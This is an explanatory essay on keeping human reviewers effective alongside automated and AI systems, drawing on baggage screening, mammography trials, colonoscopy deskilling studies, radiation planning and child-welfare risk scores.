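Operators who learn to correct faults can reduce downtime by fixing faults sooner, because they no longer wait for an engineer, or by learning what causes faults and preventing them. Suppose a machine stops 20 times a week for 15 minutes each time, or 300 minutes in total. Cutting the average stoppage to 9 minutes would reduce the total to 180, and so would cutting the number of stoppages to 12. A follow-up analysis of operators who had learned basic maintenance and fault correction therefore examined the number and length of stoppages separately, and the evidence favoured prevention. Wall and colleagues reported in 1992 that operators on a robot line also learned to prevent faults after they took over fault correction.

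These findings partly support Kelly's argument against job satisfaction as the explanation, since preventing faults is a better method of working. The operators in the 1990 study were also more satisfied, but satisfaction alone doesn't explain why a machine would stop less often.

However, giving operators more authority does not guarantee that they will learn. In a later programme, operators of complex machinery took on more responsibility for faults, but performance did not improve as expected. Investigators suspected that the operators lacked useful feedback, and began giving them prompt, specific information about faults they could have corrected themselves. Calls to engineers then gradually fell, and the machines were in use for more of the time. The operators reported no change in motivation, but said they shared more of what they knew.

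Control over the process also seems to affect how stressful machine work is. Bainbridge summarised a preliminary 1979 study in which Ekkers and colleagues compared operators of different control systems. Fast-moving processes were associated with high stress, heavy workload and poor health, while easily controlled processes were associated with the opposite. These were correlations with how operators described their own health, so they don't establish that a fast process makes people ill. The 1990 study by Wall and colleagues is better evidence because perceived pressure fell when the work was reorganised. Automation can also relieve one strain while adding another. *The Human Side of Robotics*, by Argote, Goodman and Schkade, describes workers' reactions to a new factory robot, which included less fatigue but also more downtime and possibly more stress.

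The bank from the earlier sections could give reviewers the equivalent of operator control by letting them change the model's instructions when they see a recurring mistake. Going by the factory results, this would help most while the model still makes many mistakes. But a reviewer who misses a bad letter gets no sign of it, and in this respect is more like a baggage screener than an operator, who can see when an assembly machine has jammed.

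### Why people miss rare targets

A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides whether it might contain a weapon or a bomb. Prevalence is the share of images that contain such a target. When prevalence is low, people miss a larger share of the targets, which researchers call the prevalence effect.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

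The prevalence effect is related to the vigilance decline, but the tasks differ. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in the classic vigilance experiments, people watched for signals that soon vanished, so anyone whose attention had wandered lost the chance to respond. A screening image stays on display until the searcher chooses to move on, so the searcher can miss a rare target while it is still in view.

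Screeners may miss more targets when targets are rare because they stop looking too early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray screening, reports that people answer "absent" more quickly and look at fewer objects when targets are rare. They may also need more convincing before they answer "present". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence with prevalence of around 50%, drawn from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target (a standardised effect of 1.80) but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other things (0.13).

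Signal detection theory calls these two quantities the threshold and the sensitivity. Their formulas use the function z, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener flags.

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

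The table below uses the miss rates from the 2005 experiment and, for illustration, an assumed sensitivity of 3 in both columns. It applies the two thresholds to 1,000 bags, 10 of which contain a threat.

| | Lenient threshold (0.02) | Strict threshold (0.98) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats missed | 7% | 30% |
| Harmless bags flagged | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Threats missed, of 10 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Harmless bags flagged, of 990 | 63 | 7 |
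| Total mistakes | 64 | 10 |

A screener who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would choose the strict threshold, but missing a threat is much worse than searching a harmless bag. Moving to the lenient threshold means searching about 25 more harmless bags for each additional threat found, and most airports would surely accept that. But if only one bag in 100,000 contained a threat, it would mean nearly 25,000 searches, with passengers waiting for each one. So a screener may use a strict threshold without being lazy or bored.

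Professional experience does not seem to help much. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who were radiologists and transport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The baggage screeners' rate is far above what the laboratory experiments produce, so rarity is unlikely to explain all of it.

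The pooled estimate of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the necessary data were missing. Still, the direction of the shift is unusually consistent for a psychology result. Most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2 to 5%, while the prevalence of threats at airports is well below 1%.

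The prevalence effect also means that reviewers of an AI system may get worse at catching errors as the system improves. Suppose a tenth of the bank's drafts are bad and the reviewers miss a tenth of those, so 10 bad letters go out in every 1,000. A new model gets only 1% of drafts wrong, but the reviewers now miss 30% of the bad ones, so 3 bad letters go out. Customers are better off, but the number of bad letters has fallen by 70% while the model's errors have fallen by 90%.

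### Breaks, slower work and other remedies

Screeners beside a moving belt work under time pressure because passengers are waiting for their bags, but some airports now send the images to staff in a separate room. Removing the time pressure may have other benefits, but laboratory evidence suggests that it would not remove the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues made people wait before they could answer, the effect persisted. Caruso and colleagues found that people with no time limit still became less willing to report a target when targets were rare. The size of this shift did not differ reliably from that in experiments that allowed less than six seconds or between eight and twelve, although experiments with strict deadlines often use simpler images, which makes the sizes harder to compare.

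Legal limits on continuous screening are meant to reduce fatigue and the vigilance decline. Under the European Union's 2015 implementing regulation on aviation security, screeners should not normally review an uninterrupted stream of images for more than 20 minutes, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. Twenty minutes is within the half hour that Bainbridge gave for effective attention. However, breaks do not change how rarely screeners see a threat.

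Researchers have tried many other remedies, mostly without success. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved the detection of rare targets. It interrupted the search with short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms.

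*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later attempts. In one, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly than before. In another, researchers asked people which item looked most like a target instead of whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but at a checkpoint this method would flag an object in every bag. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

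### Fictional threats in real bags

Threat image projection software makes screeners see threats more often by inserting pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of travellers' real bags. A screener who detects one learns immediately that it was fictional. Many countries require airports to use the system. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

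The pictures are what the first section called seeded errors, and so far they have mainly been used to train screeners and monitor their performance. They might also help screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite field research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said that the system made their work more engaging. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because airports that adopt such a system may differ from the others in training or management. Performance data from the system are classified, so it is hard for outside researchers to learn more.

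A similar idea has done less well in medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* examined adding catch trials, which are known cases placed among the ordinary ones, to breast screening. The catch trials did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

Becker and colleagues studied the mechanism in the laboratory, using letters instead of images of luggage. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In one half of the session, the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback, either all together or scattered among the ordinary displays. The scattered trials, called probes, always contained a T. With the extra trials, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms did not increase. Scattering the trials worked about as well as grouping them.

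The second experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O. When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. An eye-tracking experiment suggested that this was because probes changed where people looked first. They started with items resembling the letter they had seen most often in the probes. The overall detection rate rose from 68% to 76% with probes, but people inspected no more items before deciding that a display had no target.

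A final experiment compared probes with and without feedback. Probes without feedback improved detection only of the letter that appeared in most of them, while adding feedback improved detection of the less common letter as well. Becker and colleagues concluded that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common. They doubt that airports could insert probes often enough, and in enough varieties, to cover everything a screener needs to find. Seeing many guns might also make people better at finding bombs, since both are weapons, but this is still an open question.

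The pooled results from Caruso and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback matters. People searching for rare targets became even less willing to report one when they were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because almost all of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In the probe experiments, people received feedback only on the probes. The bank could likewise tell reviewers how they did on seeded errors, without showing a "correct" message after every sound draft.

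Threat image projection targets screeners' attention and gives them feedback they rarely get from real bags. It gives them no more authority, and they can't affect what arrives in the next bag. The factory operators, by contrast, gained authority and learned to prevent faults, so the machine itself ran better. A bank could combine the two approaches by seeding errors to keep reviewers alert and letting reviewers correct the model's instructions.

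### What seeding costs

The probe experiments added a lot of targets. The 250 ordinary displays contained 25, and the 50 probes brought the total to 75 in 300 displays, so prevalence rose from 10% to 25%. An employer can work out what a similar increase would take. If a queue holds N real items and a share p of them are bad, the number of seeded errors needed to bring the share up to q is

seeded errors = N × (q − p) ÷ (1 − q)

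If 3% of 1,000 drafts are bad, the bank would need to add 78 seeded errors to raise that share to 10%, or 293 to raise it to 25%. At a minute per draft, that adds about 1.3 hours of reading in the first case and nearly five in the second. Adding ten seeded errors would raise the share only to about 4%.

Heavy seeding can also distort the measurement. If most of the planted errors are wrong fees, reviewers will start looking for wrong fees. They might come to catch 90% of those but still only 60% of the fraud complaints the model misfiled. If the two kinds of error are equally common in practice, the true detection rate would be 75%, but a test made up only of wrong fees would show 90%. One precaution would be to seed a few errors of kinds reviewers rarely see in tests and score those separately.

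Bainbridge objected to seeding for a different reason. People had often suggested overcoming the vigilance problem by artificially raising the rate of signals, but if the extra signals were computer failures, operators would stop trusting the computer. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Fictional guns avoid the loss of trust, since they don't make the X-ray machine look unreliable. But a planted error in a model's draft looks like the model's own mistake, and so does a dangerous command that an experimenter slips into a coding agent's requests.

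Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should protect their trust in the model. It might also make seeding less effective, if seeding works by making errors seem common, but the probe experiments give some reason for optimism. Participants received feedback only on the extra displays, so they could have worked out which displays were extra, and their detection of real targets still improved.

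## Doctors reading scans with AI

Like baggage screeners, radiologists who read screening mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, are looking for something rare. In the Swedish screening programme, they find cancer in about five of every thousand women. The prevalence effect should make these cancers easier to miss. To catch more of them, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each woman's images, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

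Hospitals can use AI to suggest a verdict on a scan, mark suspicious spots, decide how many doctors look at the image, or give an extra opinion that the doctors see only after giving their own. The results vary a lot between these arrangements.

### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

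| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job and still got over half of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway beginners but was surprised that they affected highly experienced readers too.

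The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm a real system would do. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The AI's suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the main set, which would be a very poor record for a real product. At that rate, inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of cases right. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would get about 77% right (0.95 × 79.7 + 0.05 × 19.8). They would still correct only a fifth of the AI's mistakes, and perhaps fewer, because the mistakes would be rarer. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well these radiologists would have done without one.

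A newer experiment does have that baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that long experience protects readers completely. In both experiments, the AI's errors misled inexperienced readers the most.

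### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested AI in ordinary screening of almost 106,000 women. Half the women, chosen at random, had standard double reading, and the other half had reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software first gave each set of images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read sets that scored 1 to 9, and two read sets that scored 10.

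*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, says that the radiologists knew the risk score before they read the images. They first read the images without any marks, and for scores of 8 to 10 they looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious spots. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

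*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed or that were not yet visible, and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

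| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

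Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false positives. Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, the AI group would have saved nearly 1,000 hours over the trial, though nobody measured the actual time.

The interval-cancer result is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, with a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It showed that halving the reading for most scans did not make screening much worse by this measure, and may have made it better.

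Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the difference must consist of cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after follow-up ended, or never. The distinction matters because treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble harms the patient. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence.

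### Did the radiologists still use their own judgment?

MASAI shows that handing work to AI need not weaken human judgment, at least when judgment is measured by how well doctors and AI perform together. It also shows one way to design for a known human weakness. Lång and colleagues wrote that they meant to use the bias the AI introduced. They expected a low score to make radiologists less willing to recall a woman and a high score to make them more willing. In signal detection terms, the score was supposed to shift their threshold to suit each group of images.

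In the interim results, screening detected one cancer for every 14 women whose images scored 10, one for every 212 whose images scored 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 whose images scored 1 to 7. Unlike baggage screeners, these radiologists knew when they had reached the images most likely to contain a target.

They also disagreed with the AI quite often. The AI flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189 of them, or 39%, and 136 of those had cancer. The interim report came too early to show whether any of the other 301 women later developed cancer.

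The trial gives only indirect evidence on whether the radiologists became worse at reading without AI. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so the same people did both. If using AI had quickly made them worse at reading without it, the control group's results should have been worse than expected. Radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, and the researchers had expected 5 from the programme's earlier record. But two people read each examination in that group, which could hide a small decline in each reader's performance. Enrolment lasted about 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warned that good results could encourage over-reliance later. Many Swedish regions have since started to introduce the method.

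The trial used a single version of the software, so the radiologists' decisions did not change the AI during it. The adaptation to human judgment came earlier, when the researchers decided who would read which images and what those readers would see.

### Before, alongside or after

Recording one's own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is only one possible order. Medical studies have tried several:

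- In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists had the suggested category before they gave their own.
- In colonoscopy, the AI marks possible growths on the live video while the doctor is searching.
- In MASAI, the score came first, but the marks came after an unaided look.
- In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training rated mammograms by themselves and then reconsidered with the AI's output.

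Trainees in the 2026 study who changed a rating said they sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept their rating and changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. So people can still defer to a machine after committing to an answer, and they may feel reassured without looking at the image again.

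Recording the doctor's first answer also lets a hospital measure the AI's influence. Suppose a doctor changes 40 out of 1,000 ratings after seeing the AI's, and later tests show that 28 of the changes were improvements and 12 were mistakes. The AI has produced a net gain of 16 correct ratings, and it has led the doctor to replace a correct rating with a wrong one 12 times. If the doctor sees the AI's answer first, the hospital can't tell which ratings the AI changed.

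*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was above a set limit, doctors met to discuss the case, even if neither radiologist had been concerned. This worked better than two radiologists alone. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 that one radiologist plus the AI matched two radiologists, and that replacing a radiologist with the AI reduced false positives overall.

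Both Swedish studies therefore had good results with opposite policies on what radiologists should see. The studies differed in much more than the order of judgments, so comparing them cannot show which order is better. In MASAI, the software had to score the images before anyone read them, because the score determined how many people would. A hospital could use the score this way and still keep the readers' judgments independent if it hid the score from them and mixed the examinations so that the worklist did not reveal it. But it would then lose the shift in threshold that Lång and colleagues wanted.

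Human colleagues can influence one another in the same way. In both groups of MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision, which is normal practice in that region, so standard double reading there did not provide two independent opinions.

I think this evidence favours having inexperienced readers judge a scan before they see the AI's output when the AI's errors are hard to spot.

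### Endoscopists on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors who had become used to it still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

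The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so they had already learned to work alone. The drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, although the study was too small to support much of a conclusion about these.

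This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for everything that might have changed between autumn and winter, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. *Augmentation or erosion* lists time trends, case mix and season among the possible explanations.

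Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths shift their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They called this skill reallocation and thought it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, writing alongside them, were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI help, and suspected that doctors were waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching.

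Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials. They also raised the possibility that existing trials overstate the benefit of AI. Pooled results from 20 randomised trials show that AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but if the doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, their unaided work may have got worse. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, and now find them in 30% with it and 22% without it. A trial would report a gain of eight points, although detection with AI is only two points higher than it was before AI was introduced.

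*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

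| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If doctors get into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, they may lose it once the marks are gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might be temporary in this way.

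The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about a year and a half after their first, so ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did no more than 25 examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study followed only six doctors.

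These findings are some evidence that experienced doctors search less well without AI while they are still getting used to having it, but not yet evidence of the permanent loss that Bainbridge predicted. A hospital could check its own staff by following van de Sande and colleagues' advice to record performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular work with the AI switched off.

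### A year with an AI that drafts treatment plans

Detection rates are a poor guide to how doctors experience such a change. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with cancer specialists at a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment, which the researchers called RadPlan. The radiation has to hit the tumour and spare healthy tissue. A doctor guides the treatment, a dosimetrist designs the plan, and a physicist looks after the machines. RadPlan drafted an initial plan for them to review and adjust. The researchers studied 42 people, including eight administrators, through interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while working.

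Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. But after a few months one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." The doctor less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a bad plan. A dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. No errors followed, so the hospital's figures didn't reflect these changes, and one administrator asked what the problem was.

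By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, it took longer than it used to. This was an informal exercise with no measured baseline, and most of the other evidence of lost skill is self-reported, so the study is better evidence of how the work felt than of lost skill. Ehsan and colleagues left measuring how fast skills decline and recover to future studies.

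Early on, staff described RadPlan as a teammate or an assistant. Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or bystanders in their own practice. They worried less about losing their jobs than about their work no longer needing their expertise. A few worried that managers would see them as expensive supervisors for the software, although the hospital did not act on such a view during the study.

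Some of them found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. People had to form their own judgment first, and then saw how it compared with the AI's.

The researchers also added a display that showed who had changed earlier plans, when and why. Staff said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to approve its plans automatically. One doctor reported that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed, and the team used such records to argue successfully against a staff cut. The display did not feed these changes back to the AI. A physicist wanted RadPlan to become less confident wherever staff kept overriding it, but this remained a request.

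When a physicist called for protected time to plan by hand, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But planning some cases by hand would add fairly little time. If the 15% applies to working hours, plans that once took 100 hours now take 85. Making one plan in ten by hand would bring the total to 86.5 hours, and the hospital would keep nine-tenths of the time it had saved.

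## Officials reviewing risk scores, and the laws that require them to

A doctor can often learn from later tests whether an AI was right about a scan. Officials who use risk scores to decide which families to investigate, or which women the police should protect, get much less feedback. Their decisions also affect the outcome, so if an investigator visits a family with a high score and nothing bad follows, the score may have been wrong or the visit may have helped.

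### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives thousands of calls a year about children who may be neglected. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse, but for most other reports the county's staff decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool draws on county records, including those from past child-welfare cases, courts and jails.

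The first version combined two predictions: whether the child would enter foster care within two years of an investigation, and whether someone would report the child again if there was no investigation. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could cancel it.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) describe the routine in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. A caseworker gathered information, assessed the danger and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then read the report with its score and made the final decision. The caseworkers therefore formed their own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They had often spoken to the caller and could open county records themselves.

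Caseworkers had information that the score left out. In one case the researchers observed, a family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another, the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended investigating because the report combined alleged drug use with young children, earlier truancy and dental problems.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that the screeners did not learn what happened to a family after they made their recommendation.

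### A fault that worked like a test

For roughly the first year and a half, some reports got the wrong score because a technical fault made database queries return zeros instead of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The fault had in effect put errors into some real cases, which no agency could ethically have done on purpose.

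| Reports | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| All reports in the analysis | about 45% |
| Flagged for mandatory investigation | 66% |
| Flagged for mandatory investigation by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, true score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, true score the same or lower | about 30% |

Staff investigated about twice as many of the families whose scores were too low. If they had followed the tool, the last two rows would be equal. Even when the fault had lowered a family's foster-care score by more than 12 points, staff were as likely to investigate as when the family carried the mandatory flag.

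The results of later investigations suggest they were right. When investigators visited families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose true score was higher and for only 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the scores, so they were not just agreeing with the tool.

Staff did less well with scores that were too high. The difference was clear only among the highest scores, and staff still investigated 57% of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been warranted, because a family whose true score is below 18 may still need a visit. But the result suggests that screeners found it harder to discount a score that was too high than to recognise danger when the score was too low.

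The study also doesn't show that anyone noticed the errors. Someone who forms a judgment first and gives the score little weight will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even without knowing which are wrong. That still protects families, but it doesn't fix the tool, and the wrong scores continued until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the fault if the screen had displayed the data behind each score, but that they might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records.

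It probably also helped that the staff had time to inspect the records and had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised a similar question about plant operators who had never run the process by hand.

The way the county handled overrides may also have reduced this independence. An internal analytics team discussed overrides of the mandatory flag at monthly meetings. In interviews in 2021, some staff said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment to avoid overriding too often. They had to explain each override in writing but rarely got a useful reply, and some had stopped offering corrections. They believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. The evidence from the fault dates from 2016 and 2017, when reviewers may have been more independent than they were later.

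### Racial disparities with and without the tool

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone, investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. Their first answer was a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, which the workers reduced to 9. The county then supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations, with these results:

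| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The second analysis supported the main finding but not an earlier finding about accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate.

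Interviews with 13 staff suggest how the workers narrowed the gap. Many thought the tool overstated the risk for families who had often used public services or had criminal records, and they gave less weight to scores that seemed to depend on that history. Black families in the county are more likely to have such a history, so the correction affected them most. Most of those who discussed race said they did not base decisions on it, though five caseworkers took account of racial bias among the people who report families. This explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions.

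Rittenhouse and colleagues also credit the tool with narrowing a racial gap in investigations. They compared almost 80,000 reports from before and after its introduction. Beforehand, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Two of the three authors had helped develop the tool, and the method assumes that nothing else changed the gap at the same time.

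The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Workers made outcomes less unequal than the tool alone would have, and the tool seems to have made them less unequal than they were when workers decided alone. Estimates of the tool's effect differ, and the gap in the table fell by less than a point. Stapleton and colleagues counted children rather than reports, covered fewer years and made no statistical adjustments.

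Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell most among the highest scores, where investigation was the default and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. It fell there by 6 points, or 65%. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and later partly returned, but the reduction among the highest scores lasted. So the discretion that let staff correct the tool's errors had also let them treat similar families differently, and a default that they could overrule seems to have reduced this unequal treatment while still letting them correct errors.

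*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in another child-protection agency, where workers had access to a risk score in some cases but not others. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations, but in this experiment the effect was among low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, only 4% of the children in that setting were Black, and the score came with no default decision. Both studies found that a score can make decisions more equal, but they differ on how it does so.

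### Spanish police and the VioGén rating

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how it works. A police officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each item, such as whether the man has used weapons, as present or absent. The latest version published at the time had 39 items. A formula turns the answers into a risk rating, which determines the protection she receives. At the lowest ratings officers check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they may guard her house.

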